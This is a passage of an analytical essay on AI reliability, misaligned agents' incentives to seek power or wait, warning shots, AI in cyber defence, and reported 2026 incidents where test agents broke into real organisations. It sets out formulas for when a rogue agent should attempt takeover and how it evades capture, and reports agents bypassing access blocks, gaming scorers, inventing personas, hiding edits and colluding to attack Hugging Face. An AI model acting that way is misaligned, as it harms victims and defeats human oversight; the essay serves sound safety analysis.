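An agent that cares about its future might want better odds than these before trying anything. Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, analyses this choice in the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* An agent with some reason to seek power may have better reasons not to, so he thinks it is too vague to argue, as people often do, that an AI would seek power because power is useful for almost any goal.

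He compares the agent's best rogue option with its best honest one. The comparison depends on the chance of success, how much the agent values what it would gain, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, how bad failure would be, and how good the honest option is. His example is an employee who thinks she has a 50% chance of successfully stealing about $10 million from her company. She would then have to live under a false identity in another country. Whether she tries depends on how much she likes her job, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how much she fears the police.

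A formula much like the firm's rule for dropping review captures part of this. If success would leave the agent better off than the honest option by *G*, and failure would leave it worse off by *C*, then the attempt is worthwhile when

*p* > *C*/(*C* + *G*)

If failure is as bad as success is good, the agent needs a success rate above 50% for an attempt to be worthwhile. If failure is nine times as bad, it needs a rate above 90%, and if failure is 99 times as bad, above 99%. An agent with nothing to lose will make the attempt however unlikely it is to succeed. The number of nines an agent needs therefore depends on how much it has to lose, just as a firm's threshold depends on the cost of an error.

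Carlsmith argues that the risk of failure stops mattering only when an AI could take over extremely easily. He expects future agents to be capable of planning to seek power, but thinks it is much less clear that seeking power would be their best option. Developers can influence this by making honest behavior more attractive or rogue behavior less likely to succeed.

### What has to happen after a failure

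The capture formula assumes that people stop the agent whenever a failed attempt leaves evidence. But somebody must first notice the attempt, understand what caused it, and respond effectively. Suppose that 10% of attempts leave evidence, and that each of these three steps happens half the time. Then only one attempt in 80 leads to capture. An agent with a 1% chance of success per attempt would have a 44% chance of succeeding before it is caught, instead of 9%. For the 1,000-step plan, the chance of avoiding capture would rise from 37% to 88%.

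When an agent causes damage, its unreliability can make it harder to tell why. In a firm whose agents often delete the wrong files, a deliberate deletion looks like one more mistake. As agents make fewer mistakes, sabotage should stand out more. A misaligned agent may therefore find it easiest to hide what it is doing while agents are still too unreliable to be trusted to work on their own.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are pessimistic about the response. In *Will there be warning shots?*, written for the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they contrast AI developers with the investigators who examine every plane crash in minute detail. They argue that when an AI behaves in ways nobody intended, its developer retrains it until the behaviour is rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong. They exaggerate if they mean that no developer ever investigates. But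 if retraining leaves the harmful aim in place, people have stopped only one attempt, and the agent may try again.

Retraining could even make later attempts more dangerous. In Cold Takes' *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, Holden Karnofsky imagines AIs that exploit security flaws to steal money. Their developers train them not to, and the thefts become less frequent. But developers can penalise only the thefts they discover, so the AIs may learn to avoid only those. If this cut *d* from 10% to 1% while *p* stayed at 1%, the chance of eventual success would rise from 9% to 50%. Reported incidents would fall just as they would if the developers had removed the AIs' aim. Karnofsky offers the story to illustrate a danger, not as evidence that training usually works this way.

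### Would a misaligned agent wait?

The usual answer is that it would. *Scheming AIs* (2023), also by Carlsmith, explains that people who detect misalignment will often shut the AI down or modify it, and either can prevent it from achieving its goals. A misaligned AI therefore has a reason to behave well while it is weak. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the change in behaviour once it is strong a "treacherous turn". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also holds that it is rational for such an AI to appear aligned until people can no longer intervene. Yudkowsky's hypothetical AI waits until it can hide everything.

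*Can the AI afford to wait*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that an AI might attempt a takeover even when its chances were poor, because later it might have none. Training may alter the AI's goal before it can act, and its developer may change the goal deliberately or abandon the AI for a better model. People would hardly care if one unintelligible goal replaced another, but it would be a disaster for an AI that had the first goal. The essay suggests that the first AI capable of a takeover could be worse than people at many mental tasks and still have many of the weaknesses of current language models.

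The essay describes the decision as weighing "goal decay" against improving odds. A simple calculation shows what this means for reliability. Suppose an agent could act now with success rate *p*, or wait for the next model, when the rate would be *p*′. The chance that its aim survives until then is *s*. If losing the aim is as bad as failing, waiting is better only when

*s* × *p*′ > *p*

An agent whose success rate would double with the next model should wait if *s* is more than 50%. But *p*′ cannot exceed 100%, so waiting is never worth more than *s*. If each new model brings a 10% risk that the aim is lost, the agent should act by the time its success rate reaches 90%. It should wait for 99% only if that risk is 1% or less. An agent that expects its developer to replace it therefore has no reason to wait for many nines.

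The risk could be substantial. Claude Opus 4.7 came two months after Opus 4.6. At that pace, a goal with a 90% chance of surviving each new model would have a 53% chance of lasting a year. The risk is much lower if successive models share the training mistake that produced the goal, because the agent could then leave the job to a successor. The goal might also survive because it doesn't affect an AI's performance in training, so training wouldn't select against it. *Can the AI afford to wait* argues that nothing in particular about training would then preserve it either. An AI might manipulate its own training to protect the goal, but this matters only if it could do so before it became capable of a takeover.

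The argument so far assumes that the agent weighs its chances carefully. One commenter on the essay expected systems to vary, with some breaking out early even when that was irrational and others waiting too long. Another thought that any system with more than about a 5% chance of permanently disempowering humanity would probably behave quite rationally, though he expected weaker AIs to act recklessly before then. A third considered premature attacks extremely likely, mainly because an AI might overestimate its chances, but doubted that fear of losing its goal would drive it to attack. Another objection was that an AI might have options besides attacking and waiting. If it were less powerful than the rest of the world combined, it might openly admit that its values differed from other people's and pursue them by less drastic means.

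The commenter who expected misaligned agents to vary in patience is probably right, and that variation makes early attempts more likely. If 95 out of 100 misaligned agents are patient and five are reckless, the five will act first. An agent with a short-term aim, such as one that steals a password to finish an invoice today, also gains nothing by waiting for a more capable successor. Carlsmith makes the related point that large-scale power-seeking requires an aim with a time horizon long enough for the agent to gain power and then use it. So the agents with a reason to wait are mostly those with long-term aims, which are also the most likely to try to take control.

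### Would early failures be warnings?

If some agents act too early, their failures might alert people to the danger, which writers on AI risk call a warning shot. In *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios*, Kokotajlo counted an event only if it changed the minds of more than half of the relevant people who were sceptical or dismissive of existential risk from AI. An AI that tried to conquer the world but conquered only North Korea would presumably qualify. He thought such scenarios implausible because few AIs would be capable enough to frighten people but not capable enough to succeed, and those few would probably realise this and wait. The exception he found most plausible was an AI with little to gain by waiting, which might gamble on a 1% chance of success. He gave something like this about a 5% probability.

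Christiano replied that by Kokotajlo's standard, even COVID-19 would probably not count as a warning about worse pandemics. He expected many smaller failures that looked like malice, such as AI employees embezzling money, AI assistants threatening their users and AI soldiers deserting. He thought Kokotajlo's narrow range of capability made sense for taking over a country, but not for killing many people or scaring the public. It also seemed to require all AIs to want to take over the world, which Christiano thought only 10–20% likely. He thought it much more likely that people would gradually eliminate the visible failures and be left with patient, treacherous AIs. Whether the earlier failures counted as a warning would depend on how far people were willing to generalise from them.

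Christiano was closer to the truth about whether failures come early. By August 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares could list AIs that had cheated on programming tasks, tried to blackmail their operators and tried to escape from their servers, the last two in laboratory tests. None of these AIs was close to being able to take over the world, so at least some misaligned AIs act before they are sure of success.

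Yudkowsky and Soares instead conclude from the list that the world responded with "a collective shrug". They also argue that a superintelligent AI would not make a clumsy mistake that warned people, so any clear disaster would come from a weaker system and people could easily blame something else. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies could say that the world needed better AI to defend against pandemics. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that COVID-19 did not lead to a global ban on making viruses more dangerous in laboratories, even though researchers still disagree about whether a laboratory leak caused it.

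*Warning shots for AI existential risk will society answer* (2026) argues that a useful warning must come early enough, be vivid, sudden and surprising, and turn people against further AI development. People must also attribute it to AI and have a suitable policy ready. Few likely events meet all these conditions. A pandemic would be vivid, but investigators might never establish that AI had helped to cause it. Past cyberattacks suggest that public reaction depends more on disruption to daily life than on the attackers' technical skill. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, and caused petrol shortages without touching the pipeline's controls. The essay argues that this made a deeper impression than a more sophisticated attack that cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours in 2015. According to the essay, the most likely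 response to a serious AI cyberattack is more investment in AI for defence.

Small warnings can even reassure people. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* observes that reports on industrial disasters always turn up many earlier warnings. Because nothing terrible followed at the time, people with an incentive to ignore the warnings concluded the danger was exaggerated. Early failures by AI agents could have the same effect if each one does little harm.

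Yudkowsky and Soares and *Warning shots for AI existential risk will society answer* both support halting the development of more powerful AI, so they judge a warning by whether it would help achieve that. Stopping a single misaligned agent takes much less, because its developer can shut it down without persuading sceptics or waiting for a new law. A failure that the public ignores may therefore still end that agent's attempts. To stop other models with the same aim, developers would have to find out what produced that aim and remove the cause from those models too.

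## What defenders need from their own AI systems

How often a misaligned agent gets caught depends on how well its targets detect and stop intrusions. Many organisations would like AI to do this work, because attacks may be too fast and too numerous for people to handle. But defending a network is more like office work than like breaking in, because the defender has to get it right every day, on every machine, and suffers the consequences of its own AI's mistakes. If defence takes as many nines of reliability as paying invoices unsupervised, attackers will be able to use unreliable AI well before defenders can.

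### Why mistakes cost defenders more

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments from the literature on cyber conflict that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. One of the arguments for attackers is that defence requires reliability. An organisation needs its computers to keep running, so it can't restart them every time a security update arrives, and an update that crashes them causes the kind of disruption an attacker might want. Lohn's example is the faulty 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike, which grounded airlines and disrupted businesses in many industries. These failures were correlated because the same fault reached all the businesses at once.

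Lohn thinks poor reliability probably matters less to attackers, since one success is often enough for them, although a failed attempt can reveal their intentions, tools and servers. Withers (2025) agrees in *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the think tank CNAS, and adds that attackers who tolerate collateral damage lose least when their AI fails. In 2017 Russia used a malicious program called NotPetya against Ukrainian businesses, and it spread around the world and caused more than $10 billion of damage. A government that accepts such damage has little reason to wait for an AI agent that hits only its intended targets.

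Some attackers have a reason to wait for more reliable agents. A state that hits the wrong target risks retaliation, and Lohn argues that governments may want better than human reliability before they let an agent attack by itself, because they don't let even reliable people make many of these decisions. So the claim that attack needs no reliability is true of criminals and reckless governments, but not of every attacker. A misaligned agent with a lot to lose would also have to be careful.

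### A million events a day

Suppose an AI system monitors a company's network and blocks whatever it classifies as hostile, without human approval. It processes a million events a day, such as logins and downloads, and ten of them are hostile. It blocks all ten, but also blocks 0.1% of the harmless ones. That is three nines of reliability, but it means about 1,000 false blocks a day, so 99% of its blocks are mistakes. It would need six nines to make only one false block a day.

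| Harmless events judged correctly | False blocks a day | Share of blocks that are mistakes | Break-even cost of a hostile event, in false blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10,000 | 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 99% | 100 |
| 99.99% | 100 | 91% | 10 |
| 99.999% | 10 | 50% | 1 |
| 99.9999% | 1 | 9% | 0.1 |

Overall accuracy is useless here. A system that never blocked anything would be right about 99.999% of events.

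False alarms are an old problem in computer security. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a small installation that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 means that a third of its alarms are false. At a rate of one in 1,000, about 98% are false, and Axelsson expected the person on duty to learn to ignore them all. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is expensive when few users are hackers, but a detector is useless if nobody acts on its signals.

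Real alarms are about as lopsided. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, studied 115 million network alerts from a supercomputing centre in Illinois between 2018 and 2022. The centre had a security team of nine and received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of the alerts were linked to successful attacks. Another 49% were "benign triggers", which are correct alarms with an innocent explanation, such as an outdated program the organisation has chosen to keep. The centre lets outsiders connect from anywhere, so a company with a closed network might see a different mixture. But security staff told Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, that most of their false alarms were benign triggers, and that checking them was tedious enough to make people stop paying attention.

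A firm needs six nines to limit false blocks to one a day, but it might reasonably accept many more. The last column of the table gives the break-even point for automatic blocking. With three nines, the system makes 100 false blocks for every hostile event it stops, so it is worth having if a hostile event would cost more than 100 times as much as a false block. If a false block means that an employee has to log in again, at a cost of $5, the hostile event would have to cost more than $500. If a false block stops a factory for an hour, the hostile event would have to cost more than 100 such stoppages.

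Most hostile events also do no damage. Yang and colleagues found only 11 successful attacks in the period their alerts covered, while at least 27% of the alerts came from failed attempts. If only one hostile event in 1,000 would have done any damage, a successful attack has to be 100,000 times as harmful as a false block before the system with three nines prevents more harm than it causes.

An attacker can try to cause a defender's errors, so they aren't random. Withers compares automated defence to an immune system that can turn on the body it protects. If a system cuts off any account that behaves suspiciously, an intruder can make the administrators' accounts look suspicious and lock them out. A system that was 99.9999% reliable on last month's traffic may therefore be much less reliable against somebody trying to fool it. Withers also warns that a defensive AI could pursue aims its developers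 never intended. That misaligned agent would have permission to shut down machines and lock people out.

### Whether defenders will fall behind

These costs give defenders a reason to adopt autonomous AI later than attackers do. Until they adopt it, an attacker's agent would already be acting while a person on the defending side was still reading the alert. This widens the gap between the harm threshold and the commercial threshold, because protection from other agents is one of the jobs businesses can't yet trust an agent to do.

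Security updates show how the pressure might build. When a software company releases a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw, then attack customers who haven't installed it. Withers says this usually takes days or weeks, and that the time is shrinking. If AI cuts it to hours, customers will have to install fixes immediately, without testing them, and risk another outage like CrowdStrike's.

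But the same pressure also lowers the reliability that defenders need. Suppose a week of testing catches every faulty update, and a break-in would do as much damage as an outage caused by a faulty update. If the chance of a break-in during that week is 0.1%, a firm should skip the test only if fewer than one update in 1,000 is faulty. If AI-assisted attackers raise the chance to 5%, it should skip the test even if one update in 25 is faulty. Defenders who face faster attacks will therefore rightly accept less reliable defences, although they will be worse off than before.

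Cost may also hold defenders back. Withers points out that the most capable AI is expensive to run, and that a defender has to run it across a whole network while an attacker can concentrate on one part. The expense affects reliability because paying for repeated runs is one of the easiest ways to improve an unreliable agent's results. Lohn adds that defenders usually have more bureaucracy than attackers, and may need approval before they buy a tool or wipe an infected computer.

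Defenders can automate some actions before they have six nines. For decades, antivirus programs have removed files without waiting for the user's approval. Since 2020, the supercomputing centre has used a system that handles some alerts by itself, for example by blocking the internet address involved. These tools follow fairly narrow rules, and their owners have chosen actions that do limited harm when the rules are wrong. Defenders can introduce AI agents in the same way, one kind of action at a time.

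### Where defenders can afford errors

Looking for bugs before a product's release is probably the best defensive use of an unreliable agent. If the agent reports a bug that doesn't exist, an engineer loses some time, and often a test that makes the program crash can confirm a real bug without an engineer's help. *Why AI's current weaknesses help offense first*, a blog post that mostly stresses the attacker's advantage, gives the example of Google's Big Sleep, an agent that found an exploitable flaw in the widely used database program SQLite. Other tools and human reviewers checked the agent's claims before anyone acted on them, so frequent errors were acceptable.

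The defender, like an intruder, can also run the agent many times, but missed bugs are a different problem from false reports. Suppose a defender finds and fixes 99.9% of the bugs in a product, and an attacker finds 1,000 of the original bugs. If the two searches are independent, the chance that the defender has fixed all 1,000 is only 37%. Lohn describes a similar case, in which a much weaker attacking agent wins by finding one flaw that a stronger defending agent missed. He also describes the opposite possibility, that the stronger agent finds everything the weaker one does and more. Withers treats which of these is right as an open empirical question, though he says weaker human researchers do sometimes find flaws that stronger ones miss.

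Mistakes in sorting alarms can be serious, because people may never see an alarm that the AI dismisses. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested a language model on this task in a simulated company network modelled on Google's. The model removed 90% of the false alarms it saw, but it also dismissed between 31% and 44% of the attacks. It dismissed more attacks when the attacker planted an innocent explanation in a part of the log they could write to.

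Canale got better results by limiting what the model could decide. Fixed rules sent the most alarming cases straight to human analysts, and the model could dismiss any other case only if it was at least 90% confident. In three simulated networks, this system caught 61% of attacks with about six false alarms a day. Four-fifths of the attacks it detected reached analysts whatever the model concluded, and the model dismissed none of the other 25. That is encouraging but not strong evidence, since a model that wrongly dismissed one attack in ten would still dismiss none of 25 about 7% of the time. In three new networks, the model dismissed four attacks, and the system caught only 17% of the kinds of attack that Canale had not used to tune it. The simulation also recorded every layer of the network, which few real companies do. On a set of real login records, Canale's systems found the planted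 attackers within their false-alarm limit only once.

This is far less reliable than trusted autonomy requires, but so are people. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026), 12 employees of a security centre reviewed real alarms from their own workplace and judged 83% of the cases correctly. The sample is too small to give a precise figure. Still, a firm deciding whether to let AI sort its alarms should compare it with staff, who make mistakes and get tired, rather than with six nines of reliability.

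A firm could have the AI decide only the clear cases. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026) reports that language models detect intrusions about as accurately as older machine-learning methods on standard tests, but are often confidently wrong. The paper proposes an extra layer that makes the system abstain when a decision would push false alarms above a set limit. A person still has to decide the cases where the system abstains, so the method saves less work when the model's confidence poorly predicts whether it is right.

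Defenders can also combine imperfect checks. Suppose two independent checks each wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless events. If the system blocks only what both flag, it wrongly blocks one harmless event in a million, so two checks with three nines each give six nines together. The system also misses more attacks. If each check catches 90% of them, the pair catches 81%. Independence is hard to achieve, because a harmless event that resembles an attack will often trigger both checks. Checking the same traffic a third or fourth time won't help with such events. The second check needs different information, such as a list of the old programs that the firm has decided to keep.

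Much of a defender's work is reversible, which lowers the reliability threshold, as it did for payments that a bank holds for a day. A system can suspend an account instead of deleting it, or slow down a large file transfer until a person approves it. If a suspension is mistaken, somebody loses an hour. Wiping a computer is harder to undo, and Lohn lists it among the actions that defenders may be unwise to delegate.

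### Other advantages of defending

Several of the nine advantages Lohn lists for defenders make unreliability a bigger problem for attackers. Defenders design the network and can watch almost anything that happens on it. They can set up several barriers, and a mistake at any of them may reveal the intruder. A long attack gives defenders more time to notice. Attackers also risk retaliation and prison, because nearly all hacking outside espionage between states is illegal.

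Other advantages on the list help defenders cope with their own errors. They can keep backups and manual controls, or decide not to connect something dangerous to the internet. They can run a large model on their own powerful computers, while an intruder has to use the victim's machines or send data out of the network, and either may set off an alarm. Defenders also far outnumber attackers and share what they learn, so one company's discovery can protect thousands of others.

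AI could weaken some of this. Lohn warns that a firm that replaces its staff with agents loses people whom a hacker can't control directly, and that the remaining staff may forget how to run things by hand. If many firms rely on the same defensive AI, one weakness could expose them all. He concludes that AI will help attackers in some ways and defenders in others, but he doesn't try to estimate the net effect, and he calls his judgements preliminary.

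In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*, Lennart Maschmeyer, a political scientist at Georgia Tech, argues that attacks on important targets need creativity and deception, which AI is bad at, while defence mostly needs the fast, accurate detection it is good at. An agent sent to steal a file might attack the wrong company or invent the file's contents, and the attacker might not find out for some time. Maschmeyer expects attackers to benefit while defenders are slow to adopt AI, but he expects defenders to have the advantage later.

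Maschmeyer's evidence is mixed. AI agents helped Hugging Face detect the OpenAI agents that broke into it in July 2026, though the intruders carried out about 17,600 actions over four days. The security company Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra was hardly better at evasion than its predecessor, which supports his view of attackers. Canale's results suggest that he is too optimistic about detection, since a model that dismisses a third of the attacks it sees is not yet good at detecting them. He may well be right about large organisations, which have the most data and staff. Small firms have neither, and he expects them to be the easiest targets in the meantime.

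Defenders' needs might even bring trusted autonomy closer. Lohn notes that nearly everyone has to defend a computer system, so the market for better defences is huge, and security companies have a reason to pay for agents that make fewer mistakes. If that money produces more reliable models, other businesses will benefit, and agents will reach the commercial threshold sooner. But the money might go mostly into rules and checks around the model, as in Canale's system, which would do less for other users, such as accountants. More reliable models would also help the cautious attackers who have been waiting for them.

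### Biology, persuasion and control of institutions

Lohn expects AI to affect cyber conflict early and strongly because everything in it is digital, and developers can quickly use the results of attacks and defences to train better systems. The argument that unreliable AI favours attackers also depends on attackers being able to retry with little loss and on errors seriously harming defenders. These conditions hold to different degrees in other fields.

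In biology, a failed experiment uses up materials and perhaps weeks of work, and it may not show what went wrong. Some defensive errors do little harm. If a company that makes DNA to order wrongly flags a request, it can delay the order while somebody telephones the customer. Mistakes in responding to an outbreak can do much more harm. A vaccine for millions of healthy people has to be extremely safe, and nobody can withdraw it from those who have already had it. Attackers and defenders therefore both need more reliability than they do in computer security, and it isn't clear which side this would hold back longer. A single successful attack could also be far worse, because deaths can't be reversed the way data can be restored from a backup.

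Fraud is closer to the cyber case. A swindler can approach thousands of people, and knows at once when somebody pays. *Why AI's current weaknesses help offense first* cites the theft of $25 million from the engineering firm Arup in early 2024, in which a fake video of a senior executive only had to be convincing for one call. A filter that looks for fraudulent messages has the same problem as the network monitor, since nearly all messages are honest. But a firm can prevent many of these thefts without AI, by requiring staff to call back on a known number before they make a large payment.

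Changing the opinions of a whole country is harder for both the persuader and the defenders. The persuader has to convince many people and keep them convinced, with no clear sign of whether the effort is working. Defenders have no agreed test of which political messages are honest, and a filter that wrongly removes one honest message in 1,000 silences people.

The argument is weakest for control of institutions. An agent trying to control a particular government or company has few chances to retry, and it must stay in control afterwards. People can reverse many of its early gains, since a court can annul a decision and a board can dismiss a manager. False alarms are also less disruptive when a firm monitors its own agents than when it monitors its customers. If an agent takes 100,000 steps a day and a monitor wrongly pauses 0.1% of them, somebody has to review 100 steps, but no customer has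 to be locked out. These protections last only as long as people can use them. If the firm has handed the monitoring and reviews to AI systems that share the agent's aims, pausing a step will achieve nothing.

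## Harm already done by agents not trusted to work alone

Most of the intruders discussed so far have been hypothetical or confined to simulated networks, but in 2026 agents also broke into the computers of real organisations, including a government agency. None of these agents had a record that would justify letting it work unattended, so the cases are a rough test of whether agents can cause harm before they are reliable enough to trust.

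### A blunder and a break-in

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building software with an agent from Replit. By his account, it deleted his live database after he had told it to change nothing without his permission. It also wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating live databases from the ones its agent works on.

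This was an ordinary blunder, since deleting the database brought the agent no closer to finishing the program.

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government website. OpenAI had asked it to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. A statistics portal run for Medicare, the public health insurance programme, blocked its access to some of the information. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the agent got round the restriction, opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, it saw aggregate statistics and the names of internal files but no patient records, which the portal does not hold. The government has not confirmed whether the agent also affected three other public bodies.

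Both agents were doing office work, but breaking in helped the second one, which was trying to get figures that the portal withheld. That makes the breach a case of misalignment rather than unreliability.

The government's systems did not detect the breach. OpenAI found it on 11 August, while reviewing what its models had done in earlier tests, and told Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, 30 days later. OpenAI attributed the delay to checking the facts. It sent its warning to a public mailbox for security reports, which the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called unacceptable. Services Australia then took five days to inform the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber-security authority. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports on emails and texts that reveal delays in Canberra. The government set up a taskforce to investigate the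 breach, including whether anyone broke the law.

### Breaches during hacking tests

In the other cases, somebody had asked the agents to hack something, though not the organisations they attacked.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search through 141,006 of the company's test runs, which began after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. Anthropic found six runs in which its models had broken into real organisations, three in all. Each model had been asked to find a secret hidden on a simulated network. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test. Anthropic had left out the filters and monitoring it applies to its products, though the models had received their usual safety training.

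The three models behaved differently. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs, it eventually recognised that the company was real but carried on.

Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public registry. Fifteen real systems ran the package in the hour or so before the registry's security systems removed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from that system to get further into the company's network. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then concluded that the internet it could see was simulated, partly because the date was in 2026.

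The third model, which Anthropic was using for internal research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. It stopped after it later determined that the target was real.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and says that no model pursued a goal of its own. That fairly describes the research model, which did harm because it was wrong about where it was and stopped when it realised its mistake. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, because better judgement about what was real would not have protected that company. The model reached the right conclusion and it made no difference. In two of the four runs, it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise.

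AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a challenge on simulated networks. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access, and it switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure what the models could do. In ten runs (8%), agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI has found no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions, but says several attempts came close to succeeding and that human vigilance stopped them rather than a technical barrier.

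Mythos 5 took seventeen of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run. Mythos 5 was the agent in nine of the ten runs, about a fifth of the 43 that AISI gave it. The five other models took no such actions in their combined 44 runs. A mistake in the instructions sometimes led the agents to believe that they could not solve the challenge without going beyond its limits. The mistake doesn't explain all the misbehaviour, because in some runs the agent had what it needed to solve the task properly and still misbehaved. AISI is unsure when, or how far, the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

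### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest case began with a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must use a particular flaw to break into a program and retrieve a secret code. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, intending each to work alone and without internet access. The agents had none of the hacking filters, standing instructions or automatic reviews that restrain OpenAI's products. About 95% of the agents that later joined the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not plan to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

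Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Stuck agents looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened next. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files.

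Within hours, these agents worked out how to produce the secret codes without breaking into anything. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym, and believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how this scorer worked. OpenAI was not using any such check. METR believes the agents could have got full marks by submitting the codes they already had.

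About 700 agents took part in the attack. Of 533 that were already established on the board when it began, more than 90% joined. Their reasoning shows that they knew the attack was outside their task, and they joined because they thought it would help the group. They ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. The company rebuilt the affected machines, changed its credentials, and found no sign that the agents had altered its public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. By 13 July, when Hugging Face cut them off, the agents still had no general way to fool the scorer.

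### How long the agents went unnoticed

| Case | Started | First noticed | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's three breaches | April, for the earliest | 23–24 July | Anthropic, reviewing old runs |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August | OpenAI, reviewing old runs |
| Hugging Face | 11 July | By 13 July | Hugging Face |
| AISI's test | 25 July | 28 July | AISI's security monitoring |

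There are six cases if Anthropic's breaches count separately. People caught two within about three days. The other four were discovered only when a developer reviewed old records. Discovery took nearly eight weeks for the Medicare portal and about three months for Anthropic's earliest breach.

Agents got into five organisations. Of the four for which it is known whether they noticed, only Hugging Face did. Neither of the two companies that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had detected anything, and the Australian government learned of its breach 84 days after it happened. Five organisations are too few to give a general detection rate, but these results suggest that an agent's chance of being caught on any one attempt can be low even if it is not trying hard to hide from people.

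Noticing an attack is not enough to stop it either. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the shared store to communicate. The staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop. A week later the agents' traffic put the store out of action, and OpenAI discovered that they had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the store, blocked the route they had used and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, but the agents reached the internet again the next day by a different route.

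OpenAI's security tools therefore worked at least twice before the attack. But the incident leaders did not yet realise that the agents were cooperating, so they fixed a software fault and let the agents continue.

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion, reported it to the police and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July, after a separate alarm about its systems. The attacking agents had run without safeguards. But when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safeguards obstructed its investigators, whom they could not distinguish from attackers. Hugging Face had to run GLM 5.2, a freely available Chinese model, on its own computers instead.

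### How the developers responded

Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. AISI isolated the affected machines within an hour of its alarm. OpenAI stopped ExploitGym on 20 July. By 23 July it had shut down the work of the whole family of research models, except for one version that it found and stopped on 29 July. It ended training and use of the main model on 25 July.

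All three organisations have promised tighter limits on internet access and closer monitoring of tests. OpenAI now also expects staff to pause an activity after a serious alarm unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That rule would probably have stopped the run after the alarm of 27 June. OpenAI says its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. That may be right, but the company made the estimate after studying this attack, and the next group of agents may do something the monitors do not detect.

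### What the cases are evidence for

The cases show that agents can do unauthorised damage before anyone has good grounds to trust them unattended. They also weaken the objection that people will keep agents they distrust away from anything important. AISI gave its agents internet access, Anthropic's had it by mistake, and OpenAI's obtained it themselves. In the Medicare case, the agent needed internet access to do its job.

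But the order of events may have little to do with reliability. Developers test every model before they sell it, so its first chance to do harm comes during testing, however reliable it is. An agent with five nines could have broken into the Medicare portal just as early. The cases therefore support the claim that agents can do some kinds of harm with few nines (step 3 of the argument), but they provide little evidence about whether a lack of nines is what delays commercial trust.

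The Hugging Face attack also shows that agents can achieve much more together when they share what they find. Suppose an attack has five stages, and each agent has a 1% chance of getting through any one of them. An agent working alone would complete all five about once in ten billion attempts. If 700 agents try each stage, and the first to succeed passes its result to the others, the chance of completing all five is 99.6%. The real figure would be lower, because copies of one model tend to fail in the same ways. Still, METR concluded that the agents together reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a long time.

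The agents did all this without reaching their goals. When a break-in is only a means to something else, it harms the victim even if the agent then fails, so an agent with a success rate of zero at its own task can still do harm.

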